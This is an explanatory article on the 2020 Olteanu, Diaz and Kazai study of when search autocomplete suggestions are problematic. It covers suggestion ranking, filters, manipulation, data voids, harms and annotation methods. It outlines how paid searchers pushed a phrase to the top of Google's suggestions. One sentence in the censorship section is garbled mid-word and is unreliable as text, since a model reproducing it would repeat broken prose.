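# When search suggestions are problematic: the 2020 study by Alexandra Olteanu, Fernando Diaz and Gabriella Kazai

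## How are search suggestions produced and filtered?

*When Are Search Completion Suggestions Problematic?* is a 2020 study of the full queries that web search engines suggest beneath the search box as the user types. Alexandra Olteanu, Fernando Diaz and Gabriella Kazai, all then at Microsoft, published it as article 171 in the CSCW2 issue of the *Proceedings of the ACM on Human-Computer Interaction*, and it received an Honorable Mention at CSCW 2020, a conference on computer-supported cooperative work. The researchers wanted to know when people perceive a suggestion as problematic, meaning biased, offensive or otherwise harmful. Starting from real search logs, they ran a series of experiments with crowd workers, varying what the user had typed, what the user might be looking for and which suggestions appeared. Some suggestions were problematic whatever the user had typed. Others were problematic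 only in combination with the query prefix, the part of the query typed so far, and the researchers worried that people who label suggestions may overlook these.

### From the query log to the list

Most suggestions begin as other people's searches. *On the Social and Technical Challenges of Web Search Autosuggestion Moderation* (Hazen, Olteanu and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical system. Its five authors, including Olteanu, Diaz and Kazai, all worked at Microsoft, which runs the search engine Bing. Even so, their account is generic. Search companies keep most details of their filters secret, since anyone who knew the details could get round the filters.

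Before a user starts typing, the search engine takes the queries that appear often enough in its query log, the record of what its users have submitted, and stores them. When the user types "san f", the system finds the stored queries that match this prefix and ranks them by signals such as popularity, as Mitra and Craswell describe in *Query Auto-Completion for Rare Prefixes*. Queries about San Francisco rank near the top. Filters remove whatever the company does not want to suggest, and the user sees the rest. The process repeats with every keystroke. If the user adds an "e", queries about San Fernando replace the ones about San Francisco, an example Google gave in a 2018 post.

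Search engines rank suggestions mainly by how often people search for them. Google said in 2020 that it also considers the searcher's language and location, so "driving test" brings up different lists in California and Ontario. It considers freshness too, so after a big win, a query about that game may rank above a more common query about the team. Google's current help page lists the user's past searches as another factor. According to the page, some predictions supply only a word or phrase, and these are based on word patterns across the web as well as on real searches.

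Favouring recent searches keeps suggestions current but can also promote insults. Hazen and colleagues plotted Google searches from March 2018 to September 2019 for a neutral factual query and a derogatory one about each of two polarising Americans, the politician Maxine Waters and the commentator Tucker Carlson. The derogatory searches spiked when the two were in the news, and often overtook the neutral ones when the news was bad. A system that ranks by recent frequency can then suggest the insult until the spike drops out of its time window.

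*On User Interactions with Query Auto-Completion*, a large study of Bing's logs, found that users engage much less with lower-ranked suggestions. When a user picks a suggestion, it is submitted as a query and logged again, so a suggestion that ranks high early on can keep gaining queries because of its rank, unless the engine corrects for this.

The log-based description fits the search box of 2020 better than the newest one. In May 2026 the company announced a redesigned box with AI-powered suggestions that "go beyond autocomplete", but the announcement, *A new era for AI Search*, does not explain where they come from.

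### Rare prefixes, voids and manipulation

Search traffic has a small number of very common queries and a long tail of rare ones. Many more people search for "basketball" than for "underwater basket weaving", an example from Golebiewski and boyd's *Data Voids* (2018). A log-based system has plenty of candidates for a common prefix but may have only a handful for a rare one, or none if the prefix matches no stored query. Mitra and Craswell tried to fill that gap by completing rare prefixes with endings that occur often in the log. They trained a model to rank these synthetic suggestions alongside ordinary candidates. This improved on ranking by popularity, though it also means the engine may suggest a query nobody has ever typed.

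Two different shortages affect rare queries. Olteanu and colleagues use "search void" for a topic that few or no users have searched for, which leaves few or no queries in the log. Golebiewski and boyd define a "data void" as a shortage of web content, where the relevant material for a search term is scarce, absent or of poor quality. "Harrold-Oklaunion", the name of a Texas community of roughly 500 people, was an example of both. In February 2018 Golebiewski and boyd could find only a very small number of Bing searches for it, probably their own, and the first page of results consisted mostly of software-generated pages.

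But one shortage can occur without the other. After the church shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, large numbers of people suddenly searched for the town, but hardly any good pages about it existed, so there was a data void without a search void. The reverse would be a subject that has an excellent encyclopaedia entry but that nobody looks up. Hazen and colleagues combine the two when they describe data voids as topics that few users have searched for and that reputable sources do not cover. The distinction affects the remedy, because better web pages would fill a data void but would not by themselves add queries to the log.

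Rare prefixes are easier to manipulate. If frequency decides the order, a planted query has to outnumber other queries with the same prefix, and a rare prefix has few of them. Sudden news stories can be exploited in a similar way. Golebiewski and boyd report that in the hours after the Sutherland Springs shooting, people used Twitter and Reddit to try to tie the town and the gunman to "Antifa", the left-wing anti-fascist movement, and got the word into the search suggestions.

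A search engine can suggest antisemitic queries even when no one has manipulated its logs, because very few people begin a query with "Jews are", and those who do often have quite disturbing intentions. Golebiewski and boyd think that ordinary searchers' prejudice is a much more likely explanation for these suggestions than an organised campaign.

Hazen and colleagues cite an estimate that roughly 0.5% of suggestions, across 14 million common prefixes, show signs of deliberate manipulation. The figure comes from *Game of Missuggestions*, by Wang, Mi and colleagues, who collected 114 million pairs of prefix and suggestion from Google, Bing and Yahoo! between February and May 2017. Their program first picked out suggestions whose meaning fit poorly with the prefix, such as one that added the name of a piece of unwanted software, Strongvault, to "online backup free download". It then compared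 the search results with and without the suggested words. The researchers inspected a sample of 1,000 pairs by hand and put the program's precision at 95.4%.

The 0.5% figure is Google's 0.48%, rounded; the share was 0.37% on Bing, 0.2% on Yahoo! and about 0.4% overall. More importantly, Wang and colleagues started with a million popular keywords, added about 900 gambling and pharmacy terms, and expanded from there. The estimate therefore describes commercial promotion among popular searches, and we can infer very little from it about rare prefixes, where manipulation should be easiest.

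A smaller test in the same paper better shows how little effort manipulation can take. The researchers paid a firm that advertised such services at $370 a month. The firm hired people around the United States to search Google for a chosen phrase, click through to the researchers' website and click another link there. The site recorded visits from 102 machines in 78 locations, at an average of 5.4 visits a day. Within a month the phrase was first in Google's list. This was only one purchase, and the result would presumably have been different for a prefix with heavy traffic. Manipulated suggestions lasted an average of 34 days on Google, compared with 63 for legitimate ones.

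### The filters and what they miss

Hazen and colleagues described the filters as they stood in 2020. Search engines typically combined several, because each one lets something through.

The crudest filter is a block list of offensive terms, which suppresses any suggestion containing one of them. But many words are offensive only in some contexts. "Scum" is an insult in "X is scum", where X is a person's name, but harmless in "what is pond scum", and a list of terms can only block both or allow both. Engines can instead block whole queries. This is fast, and it lets a moderator remove a reported suggestion immediately and keep it out even if a later update to the other filters would allow it. But a list of whole queries catches only the wordings already on it. In Bing's logs, Olteanu, Diaz and Kazai found "X is an eediot", a spelling that any reader understands but that a list containing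 "idiot" does not match.

Query templates generalise a little further. Software recognises people's names, moderators compile a list of derogatory expressions, and the filter catches any combination that fits a common pattern, such as "X is [insult]" or "why is X so [insult]". This works surprisingly well because most candidate queries are short, and short queries follow a limited number of patterns. The filter misses longer or less common phrasings, and people have to keep writing new rules.

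Machine-learning classifiers avoid hand-written rules by learning from queries that people have labelled as problematic or not. They detect more problematic queries than templates do, but they also raise more false alarms, and what they learn depends on the labels. Some of these false alarms would fool a person too. "Stupid girl jennifer nettles" looks like abuse of a singer but is a search for one of her songs, and "prince william trash" probably concerns refuse collection in Prince William County, Virginia. The words alone don't show what such queries mean, but checking them against a database of song titles, books and businesses can prevent these mistakes.

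When any of these filters removes a bad candidate, the next candidate moves up, and it may be a bad query that the filter failed to recognise. The N-strike rule is meant to prevent this by hiding every suggestion for a prefix if the system detects N or more problematic queries near the top of the unfiltered list. Hazen and colleagues noted in 2020 that neither Google nor Bing offered any suggestions for "jews are", "muslims are" or "catholics are", prefixes that had once produced highly inappropriate ones. They added that an outsider cannot tell which mechanism left a given prefix without suggestions.

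The rule removes harmless candidates along with problematic ones. It also depends on the other filters to flag the candidates that count towards N. In a search void, where a prefix may have only one or two candidates, a bad one could presumably get through because there are too few others to reach N.

Google's current help page describes the same general arrangement without the technical details. Automated systems try to stop predictions that are violent, sexually explicit, hateful, disparaging or dangerous, or that lead to such content. Staff then remove violations that the systems miss, along with close variants. The systems also hold back predictions that are unlikely to return much reliable content, such as unconfirmed rumours after a news event, which in effect filters for data voids like the Sutherland Springs one. The page lists separate rules on elections, health claims, named individuals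 and accusations of serious wrongdoing, with exceptions for educational or historical context, among others. Google does not say on the page how well any of this works.

### The charge of censorship

Journalists and bloggers have sometimes called this filtering censorship. During the 2016 American presidential campaign, for instance, Google had to defend itself against claims that it favoured Hillary Clinton. Hazen and colleagues point out that the charge of censorship assumes that users' queries are a kind of published content and that the list of suggestions is a platform that makes common opinions visible. On this view, removing insults about a politician steers people away from unwelcome information about that politician.

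The search companies answer that a missing suggestion stops nobody from typing the query, and that the results are the same either way. Google made this argument in 2020 and repeats it on its current help page. As a point about access it seems right to me​

et the charge this way, since anyone can still search for anything. As a point about influence it is weaker. The reason for removing a hateful suggestion is that people notice and pick what the list puts in front of them, and if that is so, removing a criticism has some effect too. The charge has its own weak spot, however. It treats the unfiltered list as a fair sample of what the public thinks, and a list that a few paid searchers can top is hardly that.

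Users seem to want filtering and to be uneasy about who does it. In *Users’ Perspectives on Content Moderation of Web Search Autocomplete Suggestions*, Jhaver (2026) interviewed 20 regular users of search engines, too few to show how common their views are. They broadly agreed that companies should remove at least the plainly inappropriate suggestions, such as those that lead to illegal content. They held the platforms largely responsible, but found it hard to say which borderline suggestions should be removed. They wanted to see more of the process, including the sources behind each suggestion, and all of them agreed that the existing tools for reporting a suggestion are hard to find.

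Search companies also say that they apply the same rules regardless of a person's party. Hazen and colleagues describe how this can fail unintentionally. If most of an engine's users lean one way, they will report insults to their own politicians more often, and moderators who block only the reported queries will protect that side more. Hazen and colleagues propose updating the detection model as well, so that it suppresses the same wording about anyone.

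Even a perfectly impartial filter can make suggestions look biased. Hazen and colleagues give the example of a polarising public figure, X. Before filtering, the suggestions for "X is" are "a liar", "a joke", "evil", "a moron", "wrong" and "dumb". When the filter removes these, the next candidates move up, which are "back", "right", "awesome", "king", "great" and "from where". None of these is offensive, but a user who knows how divisive X is may well conclude that somebody has rigged the list in X's favour. Hazen and colleagues suggest removing praise along with abuse, so that only neutral queries remain. Google's current policy on elections partly does this by ruling out predictions that could be read as a position for or against a political figure or party. For named individuals in general, Google's help page bars disparaging terms but has no matching rule against compliments.

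## What makes a suggestion problematic, and how does it do harm?

There is no standard definition of a problematic suggestion. Hazen and colleagues use the broad definition from Olteanu, Diaz and Kazai's study, which covers any suggestion that may be "unexpectedly offensive, discriminatory, or biased", or that may promote deceit, misinformation or other harmful content, including adult, violent and suicidal material. Whether a suggestion is unexpected depends on what the person was searching for. Someone who has typed most of an obscene query is unlikely to be surprised when the search engine completes it, but the same suggestion may shock someone who was looking for something else.

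Olteanu and colleagues define problematic suggestions by what people perceive as problematic. This is practical because researchers can ask people, but perceptions don't always match harm. Someone who already thinks vaccines are dangerous will see nothing wrong with a suggestion that repeats the claim, and someone who has never considered the matter may accept it without question. A study of perceptions is therefore likely to be better at finding insults than believable falsehoods.

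### The types of problem

Olteanu and colleagues compared the suggestions in their experiments with an inventory of known types. Hazen and colleagues list broad types mentioned in earlier literature and add that a finer division might be necessary in practice. The table gives examples from their list, where X is a named person and Y is a group of people.

| Type of problem | Query prefix | Suggestion |
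|---|---|---|
| Harmful speech | X is | dumb |
| Illicit activities and speech | should I try | heroin |
| Manipulation, misinformation and controversy | climate change | is not proven |
| Stereotypes and bias | Y | steal jobs |
| Adult content | how to find | porn videos |
| Other: self-harm | ways to | harm yourself |
| Other: reminders of trauma | what to do when | someone dies |

Hazen and colleagues took their examples from Bing's search logs, news stories, published research and suggestions they had come across themselves, and edited some of them. Some of the examples are therefore searches people made, which a search engine may never have suggested.

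Most of the types are broad. Harmful speech includes threats and calls for violence as well as insults. Illicit speech includes extremist recruitment and the exposure of private information, as when a search engine completes "X home address" with the address itself. The third type covers conspiracy theories and planted promotions, such as "in dogecoin" after "you should invest". Reminders of trauma differ from the rest because they aren't false, hostile or illegal. "What is it like to lose a child" is a reasonable search, but seeing it suggested may hurt a bereaved parent who was typing something else.

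The types also overlap. Hazen and colleagues mention defamation under both harmful speech and illicit speech. They list "Y are not that smart" as harmful speech and "Y are bad at math" as a stereotype, where Y is the same group in both. If annotators must choose one label per suggestion, the totals for each type will depend partly on how they label cases like these.

Some suggestions can't be classified from their words alone. "Serial killer" followed by a name is defamatory if the person has killed nobody, but an ordinary query if the person is a known serial killer, so someone has to check the facts. Political mislabelling is even harder to catch. Barack Obama's opponents falsely called him a Muslim, and a filter for offensive terms would let that through because the word itself is not offensive.

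### Targets, wording and severity

Hazen and colleagues write that problematic suggestions also vary in who or what they are about, how they are worded, and what kind of harm they may do.

Earlier research concentrated on abuse and pornography involving people, but problematic suggestions can also target activities ("cutting yourself is stupid"), illnesses ("bipolar disorder is a fraud"), businesses accused of running a scam, religions and animals. A filter that looks for insults next to people's names would miss the example about bipolar disorder, which could hurt many people who have the illness. The target can also make a suggestion more acceptable. Hazen and colleagues think a search engine may not need to suppress "was woodrow wilson a racist", because people who ask this about a long-dead president are probably interested in history.

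A query can be a statement, a question or a string of words with no grammar, and it can be vague or specific. Hazen and colleagues contrast "drug dealers" with "drug dealers in new york city". They say only that such features might be associated with certain types of problem. The second query looks more like an attempt to buy drugs, though a journalist or a worried parent could type it too.

The possible harm ranges from discomfort to physical injury, and ruder suggestions are not necessarily more harmful. "X is dumb" is offensive but fairly minor unless X is a vulnerable person. "Ways to harm yourself" contains no offensive word but is far more dangerous when shown to someone at risk of self-harm.

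Stereotypes can be harder to recognise than any of these. Hazen and colleagues compare the suggestions "softball" and "baseball" for the prefix "girls should play". There is nothing wrong with girls playing either sport, but baseball has historically been a boys' sport in the United States. Suggesting "softball" can therefore reinforce the idea that girls should stay out of baseball, while suggesting "baseball" can encourage them to ignore it. A classifier that has learned which words tend to occur together has no obvious way to tell these suggestions apart. Many people would also miss the problem, since they would have to know the history and think of the sport that the suggestion leaves out. This reading is also debatable, because a girl who wants to join a softball team may just find the suggestion useful.

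It often makes more sense to look for this sort of bias by comparing many suggestions than by judging one. The philosophers Miller and Record, in *Responsible epistemic technologies*, cite an analysis of American parents' Google searches. Parents were two and a half times as likely to ask "Is my son gifted?" as to ask the same about a daughter, and twice as likely to ask whether a daughter was overweight as to ask about a son. In fact, girls were 11% more likely than boys to be in a gifted programme, and boys were 9% more likely to be overweight. A search engine that suggested these questions in the same proportions would pass the parents' bias on to other parents, but an annotator who saw the questions one at a time would have no reason to object, because each is innocent by itself.

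### What people look at

Search suggestions appear while the user is still typing, before any search results, and Miller and Record stress that this exposure is involuntary. If someone is looking up when a television programme is on, a suggestion may spoil the plot of the next episode.

Two Microsoft studies from 2014, by overlapping teams, measured how people use the list. *On User Interactions with Query Auto-Completion* analysed 1.6 million queries from Bing's logs. People most often picked a suggestion after typing slightly more than half of the query, and 38% of picks came just after the last letter of a word. People engaged less with lower-ranked suggestions, and the researchers thought position bias could explain this. But logs alone can't establish whether people choose the top suggestion because it is at the top or because the search engine has correctly put the best one there.

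Hofmann, Mitra and colleagues, in *An Eye-tracking Study of User Interactions with Query Auto Completion*, distinguished between the two explanations by shuffling the suggestions. They asked 25 people to find answers to 14 questions, such as how high Machu Picchu is above sea level, and recorded their eye movements. The suggestions appeared in the search engine's order in about half of the 331 searches and in random order in the rest. No participant noticed a difference.

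When suggestions appeared in their normal order, people looked at the top one for an average of 555 milliseconds and the lowest for 24. When the order was random, they still looked at the top one for 524 milliseconds. They also chose it about equally often, in 16.3% of searches with the normal order and 16.9% with the random order. So the attention a suggestion gets depends mostly on its position, and a bad suggestion that reaches the top will get nearly as much as a good one.

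Hofmann and colleagues also estimated that, when suggestions appeared in their normal order, people looked at them in 97% of searches but used one in only 29%. This matters for measuring harm because search logs record the suggestions people pick, and people usually see suggestions without picking one. The group was small, with a disproportionate number of computer scientists, and the questions were all harmless. The experiment shows where people look but not what they remember or believe afterwards.

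### Harm to the searcher

Miller and Record argue that suggestions can change what people look for and what they believe. If someone types "first woman in space", Google may suggest Sally Ride, who was the first American woman in space. The right answer is the Soviet cosmonaut Valentina Tereshkova. A user could follow the suggestion to the wrong page, or take it as the answer and stop searching. An empty list of suggestions can also mislead, if the user concludes there is nothing to find.

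Miller and Record's argument about belief relies on two findings from psychology. The first is that people often remember a claim but forget where they read it, and so give it more or less credence than its source deserves. The second is the "sleeper effect", in which a message that comes with a reason to distrust it persuades people more later than it did at first. Someone might dismiss an ugly suggestion about a public figure today and half-remember it as a fact next month. This is plausible, but Miller and Record infer it from research on other kinds of message and did not test it on search suggestions. Jhaver also states that repeated exposure to biased suggestions tends to shift people's attitudes, but the interviews were not designed to measure this.

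The closest experimental evidence comes from writing tools. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, ran two preregistered experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues while an AI system offered biased suggestions. The participants' attitudes moved towards the position the suggestions favoured, both in what they wrote and in a survey afterwards. Most did not realise that the suggestions were biased or had influenced them, and warning them about the bias did not reduce the shift.

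In PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, Williams-Ceci said that attitudes shifted even among people who did not accept the suggestions. That supports Miller and Record's claim that exposure is enough. But according to the same article, writing with the program influenced people more than reading the text did. A web search involves typing a few words and perhaps glancing at the list for a second, so I expect a weaker effect there, if any.

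In *The Search Suggestion Effect (SSE)*, Epstein, Mohr and Martinez (2018) gave 661 Americans basic information about two candidates for prime minister of Australia, then showed most of them a mock search engine with one candidate's name already in the box and four suggestions underneath. Clicking a positive suggestion led to search results that favoured the named candidate, and clicking a negative one led to results that favoured the opponent. When all four suggestions were positive, support for the named candidate rose by 35.6%. When one was negative, that suggestion drew more than 40% of the clicks and support rose by only 1.8%. When all four were negative, support fell by 43.4%.

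However, a control group that saw no suggestions and went straight to favourable results shifted by 37.1%, about as much as the group that saw four positive suggestions. The slanted results seem to have persuaded people, while the suggestions determined which results they saw. The experiment is better evidence that negative suggestions attract clicks than that reading a suggestion changes opinions. On a real search engine, a negative query would not necessarily lead to pages that all favour the other candidate.

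Some evidence also comes from Google. In December 2016 the *Observer* reported that "are Jews evil" was one of Google's top suggestions for "are Jews", and Google removed it. Stephens-Davidowitz (2019), in *Hidden Hate*, compared British searches in the 12 months before and after the removal. The share of questions about Jews that asked whether they were evil was about 10% lower afterwards. Stephens-Davidowitz, a former data scientist at Google, concludes that the suggestion had led people to make a search they would not otherwise have made.

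That is probably right to some extent, since every click on the suggestion counted as a search. The 10% figure is less certain, because Stephens-Davidowitz had nothing to compare it with, such as searches for a similar question about another group that Google continued to suggest. The *Observer* story may also have affected searches. Elsewhere in the same report, Stephens-Davidowitz finds that news coverage of antisemitism can be followed by more antisemitic searches, and that such searches in Britain seemed to be heading towards a low. These would push the figure in opposite directions. Search data also cannot show what people believed, since some may have clicked out of curiosity or disbelief.

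### Harm to the people named, and to public belief

A suggestion can harm someone who never uses the search engine. Hiemstra (2020), in *Reducing Misinformation in Query Autocompletions*, describes several lawsuits over such harm. In 2010 a French appeals court ordered Google to stop suggesting "arnaque", roughly "scam", beside the name of a distance-learning company. Google argued that its algorithm only reflected what users had searched for, but the court held Google responsible. In Japan, a man who could not find a job won a court order against Google because its suggestions linked his name with crimes he had not committed.

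Miller and Record recount an Israeli defamation case in which the plaintiff's lawyers manipulated Google into suggesting "takes chocolate milk" beside the judge's name. The lawyers said they could just as easily have made it "takes bribe". The plaintiff won. Such cases are good evidence that individuals and businesses can have serious complaints, but they don't show how often a suggestion loses someone a customer or a job.

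The harm to groups is more diffuse. Miller and Record argue that prejudiced suggestions can make people less willing to trust members of the groups concerned, so society loses the knowledge and criticism those members could have contributed. Hiemstra goes further, saying that a dominant search engine's suggestions could lead a substantial number of people to doubt the Holocaust. Hiemstra gives no measurements of belief to support this, and Miller and Record's argument is also theoretical.

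Suggestions may also affect what people think others believe. In 2013 the advertising agency Memac Ogilvy & Mather Dubai made advertisements for UN Women (2013), the United Nations body for gender equality. Each showed a woman's face with Google suggestions printed over her mouth, as if to silence her. The suggestions, from searches on 9 March that year, included "women shouldn't have rights" and "women cannot be trusted", and UN Women presented them as evidence of widespread sexism.

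Miller and Record count this kind of insight as a benefit of suggestions, which can reveal views that people rarely express in public. But they warn that clicks feed back into the ranking, which is a problem if users take the list as representative. The advertisements showed that Google had offered these queries, and presumably that people had searched for them, but not how many people held the views or whether those who typed the words agreed. When HuffPost tried the same prefixes later that year, it got several of the suggestions in the advertisements, but not all.

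## How did the study test people's judgements, and what did it find?

Olteanu and colleagues showed crowd workers search scenarios and systematically varied their parts to separate suggestions that are problematic on their own from those that are problematic only when paired with the prefix. This account is based on the study's abstract and the companion paper by Hazen and colleagues, which describe the design, the main findings and many examples but give no sample sizes or percentages.

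### The design

The researchers based the experiments on query logs. People who invent test cases tend to write ones they already worry about, such as insults after a politician's name, whereas logs contain things few people would think of. In Bing's logs, for example, Hazen and colleagues found a health insurer's name followed by "of ill", where "ill" is a common slip for "IL", the abbreviation for Illinois.

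The experiments varied the query prefix, the user's possible search intent and the list of suggestions. Varying the prefix is the most direct test of context. If workers accept a suggestion after one prefix but object to it after another, the difference can't come from the suggestion's wording.

A prefix also usually fits several intents. Someone who types "why do teens" may want to know why teenagers sleep so late, or may be writing an essay about suicide. The suggestion "why do teens commit suicide", an example from Hazen and colleagues, would help the essay writer but could be a nasty surprise for the other person. Varying the intent can show how much of the objection comes from a mismatch between what the user wanted and what the search engine suggested. It can also help show what a search engine could realistically fix, because a real system has the prefix but can only infer the intent.

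The list matters because people see suggestions together. "Girls should play softball" may look different when "girls should play baseball" appears below it, and a list of compliments about a divisive politician can look rigged even though each compliment is harmless. If workers' opinions of a suggestion change when the suggestions around it change, then checking suggestions one by one will miss some problems.

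Olteanu and colleagues also compared common information needs with search voids, where a search engine has few logged queries to choose from. The engine seems more likely to suggest something that fits the prefix badly in a search void, so the comparison can test whether problems are more common there. However, researchers using logs can find topics that few people have searched for much more easily than they can find topics nobody has searched for.

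Finally, the researchers compared the suggestions with their inventory of known problems to examine why people objected. If people object to a suggestion that matches none of these problems, the inventory may be incomplete.

In the experiments, people found suggestions problematic in what the researchers call "a rich array of scenarios", many of them hard to pin down. The researchers report differences in how often the two kinds of problematic suggestion appeared, both for common needs and in search voids. Suggestions that were problematic only for certain prefixes were common enough to make the researchers worry about labelling.

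### The same query after two prefixes

Hazen and colleagues give the example "can you purchase [a gun online]", where the brackets mark the text that the search engine adds. A user who types "can you purchase" could be about to ask about stamps, foreign currency or a train ticket. They say that suggesting "a gun online" might be problematic because nothing the user had typed warranted a sensitive or controversial topic.

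If the user instead types "can you purchase a gun" before pausing, the search engine suggests the same query but adds only "online". The user has already brought up guns, so the search engine has guessed only a detail. Someone might still object, perhaps because they think online sales make it easier to avoid background checks, but that objection is to the query itself and would apply however much of it the user had typed.

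An annotator who sees only the completed query, *q*, gives it a single label, *f(q)*. An annotator who also sees the prefix, *p*, labels the pair, *g(p, q)*. A query is problematic on its own if *g* is "problematic" for every prefix that could lead to it. It is problematic for the prefix if *g* is "problematic" for some prefixes and "fine" for others. In the second case, *f(q)* must be wrong for at least one pair, however careful the annotator is, because one label can't match two different answers.

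Filters that check only the completed query have the same problem. If a search engine blocks "can you purchase a gun online", it withholds a relevant suggestion from people who have already typed "gun". If it allows the query, people asking about train tickets may see it. The filter has to check the prefix too to get both cases right.

"What does the [bible say about abortion]" is a clearer case because the completed query is a reasonable question that a search engine should answer. But "what does the" could continue in thousands of ways, and a user who sees this one may wonder why the search engine suggested religion and abortion. An annotator who saw only the whole question would have good reason to approve it.

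### The annotation blind spot

People who label logged queries to train a filter see the full query but don't know what prefix a user might have typed before seeing it as a suggestion. They will tend to label a suggestion harmless if it is problematic only for a particular prefix, and the filter will learn to treat it as harmless.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose people examine 1,000 pairs of prefix and suggestion. They flag 30 without seeing the prefix, and when they see it they flag the same 30 and 50 more. Labelling without the prefix then finds 30 of the 80 problematic pairs, or 37.5%, and underestimates the rate of problematic suggestions as 3% instead of 8%.

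Testing the filter may not reveal the mistake. If the developers test it on queries that people labelled in the same way, a filter that catches all 30 will get a perfect score for detection while missing the other 50. Collecting more labels of the same kind won't help either.

Other ways of finding bad suggestions have less of this problem. Users who report a suggestion have seen it appear after a particular prefix, and so have "red teams", groups that a company employs to probe its search engine for failures. But Hazen and colleagues warn that user reports come after the harm and favour the most obvious cases, so they can miss those that depend on context. Developers can also use software to find queries similar to known bad ones, but this depends on the examples they start with and is likely to miss other kinds of problems.

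In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) measured how context affects the labels people give to online comments. They showed 250 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to two groups of crowd workers and collected three judgements per comment from each group. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the previous comment and the title of the discussion. For example, "Nope, I don't think so" sounds harmless alone, but is much ruder as a reply to "might it be that I am sincere?"

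Workers without context judged 11 comments toxic, and those with context judged 16 toxic. Nine comments were judged toxic only with context and four only without it. Both groups judged the other seven toxic, so labelling without context found about 44% of the 16. These numbers are very small, and the two groups consisted of different people, so a few labels would probably have differed even if everyone had seen the same thing.

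*Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021) gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. People labelled a set of tweets with and without the preceding conversation, and the combined label changed for 12% of them. One of the researchers reread those tweets and found that context was not particularly important in 31% of them. Some were unclear either way, and annotators had mislabelled others. An experiment like that of Olteanu and colleagues therefore has to check how often judgements differ when the scenario stays the same.

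In a larger dataset, context made comments seem less toxic more often than it made them seem more toxic. For *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) used 10,000 comments that had each been labelled by ten people without context. They then had five new people label each comment after seeing the previous post. The share of people who found a comment toxic fell for 24.3% of comments and rose for 9.6%. For example, "Keep the hell out" seems abusive on its own, but the previous post had asked for the title of a "hell out" movie. Xenos and colleagues call the result consistent with their earlier study, although in that study context had increased the number of comments labelled toxic.

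When they reduced each comment to a yes-or-no label, 94.7% kept the same label. Because so few labels changed, the problem is easier to miss. Xenos and colleagues tested Perspective, an automated toxicity detector, with and without the previous post. The extra text made no visible difference to its accuracy across all the comments, but it clearly reduced the errors on comments whose toxicity depended on context. A developer who looked only at the overall score would conclude that context was not worth including.

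The fall in perceived toxicity also means that the invented example above is too simple, because it assumes that seeing the prefix only adds problems. If 10 of the 30 flagged pairs were fine once people saw the prefix, those 10 would be false alarms. There would then be 70 problematic pairs, and labelling without the prefix would find 20 of them, or about 29%.

These percentages don't carry over directly to search. A comment's context is extra text that the annotator hasn't read, whereas the words of a prefix usually remain in the completed query. An annotator who sees only the completed query doesn't know where the user's words end and the search engine's begin. That is less information than a comment's missing context, but the judgement in the gun example depends entirely on it.

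### When the judges disagree

Some judges would still disagree if they were shown the prefix. Hazen and colleagues list reasons why people label the same thing differently, including vague definitions, poor instructions, badly designed categories and missing context. Better preparation can reduce these problems, but judges given the same definition of hate speech, for example, may still differ because of who they are and what they know.

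For example, "black and tan" is a layered beer cocktail in the United States, but in Ireland the phrase refers to a brutal force sent to suppress the independence movement, and is mainly pejorative. An American annotator who approves it has followed the instructions correctly but doesn't know the history. By contrast, people disagree about "X is gay" because their values differ. Someone who is openly gay may see nothing wrong with the suggestion being about them, while someone hostile to gay people may find it deeply offensive, especially if X is their own name.

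A majority vote is the usual way to settle disagreements, but it can discard knowledge that few judges have. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10% of the available judges know the Irish meaning of "black and tan" and would flag it, and that five judges chosen at random vote on each suggestion. The chance that at least three of the five know the meaning is about 0.9%, so the suggestion passes more than 99% of the time. The chance that at least one of them knows it is 41%. With 25 judges, that chance rises to 93%, but the chance that a majority knows it falls almost to zero.

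Hazen and colleagues accept that a small minority may be right to find a suggestion highly problematic when most users do not, and they question whether majority agreement is the right test. Later research on other kinds of labelling supports this concern. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) cites earlier work arguing that the majority may be systematically wrong when the group targeted by a statement is a minority among the annotators, since the people with the most relevant experience are then outvoted.

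*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) looked for such disagreements by learning rules that predict what each demographic group will label unsafe. For most groups, some rules picked out samples that the group considered unsafe but the majority had labelled safe. A model trained on the majority's labels would not learn that these groups objected.

Which views majority voting leaves out depends on who the annotators are. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, concludes that majority voting typically favours a Western, white, male perspective. In the safety study, however, the annotators included more women than men, and the women's judgements were closer to the majority's. A company therefore has to look at its own annotators to find out whose views its labels leave out.

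Instead of taking a single vote, developers can keep the whole distribution of labels, so that a suggestion to which 20% of people object is recorded differently from one to which nobody objects. Another alternative is "jury learning", in which a model learns to predict each annotator's judgement and the developer chooses which groups to include on a simulated jury, and in what proportions. Both methods preserve the disagreement, but somebody still has to decide whether the search engine should show or hide the suggestion.

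Blocking a suggestion whenever anyone objects would not work either. Careless annotators could then veto suggestions, and so could the person who thinks "X is gay" is an insult. No voting rule can separate that person's objection from that of the Irish annotator who objects to "black and tan". The company has to ask for reasons and make a policy decision about which ones it accepts.

Annotators' political opinions can also affect their judgements. "X is corrupt" is derogatory about anyone, but Hazen and colleagues point out that an annotator may judge it more or less harshly depending on what they think of X. They advise designers to remove such biases or account for them. Replacing the name with a placeholder is an obvious way to do this, but an annotator then can't check whether X has been convicted of corruption. Showing the same wording with several different names would preserve this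 context and expose the bias, but it would require more labels.

### What crowd judgements can measure

Olteanu and colleagues measured people's perceptions of search suggestions rather than effects on beliefs or behaviour, so many of the suggestions people objected to might do little more than annoy them.

Crowd workers also judge suggestions under different conditions from real searchers. A worker told that a user wants information about teenagers' sleep has to imagine being that user, and has been asked to think about whether the suggestions are problematic. A real searcher has a reason to search and may only glance at the list. In *I Can't Reply with That*, a later crowd experiment on suggested email replies, Robertson, Olteanu and colleagues (2021) warned that judges may be more sensitive than people writing real emails, partly because they may give the answers they think are socially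 correct. They added that this can help in finding problems. It is less helpful for estimating how common those problems are.

Workers can also err by ignoring context completely, as they tended to do when Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed them more of the preceding conversation. The researchers then showed only the previous comment and the title, and added a question that workers could answer only by comparing the previous comment with the one they were judging. A prefix is much shorter than a conversation, but a worker who skips it will judge the suggestion alone, and the experiment will understate how much the prefix matters.

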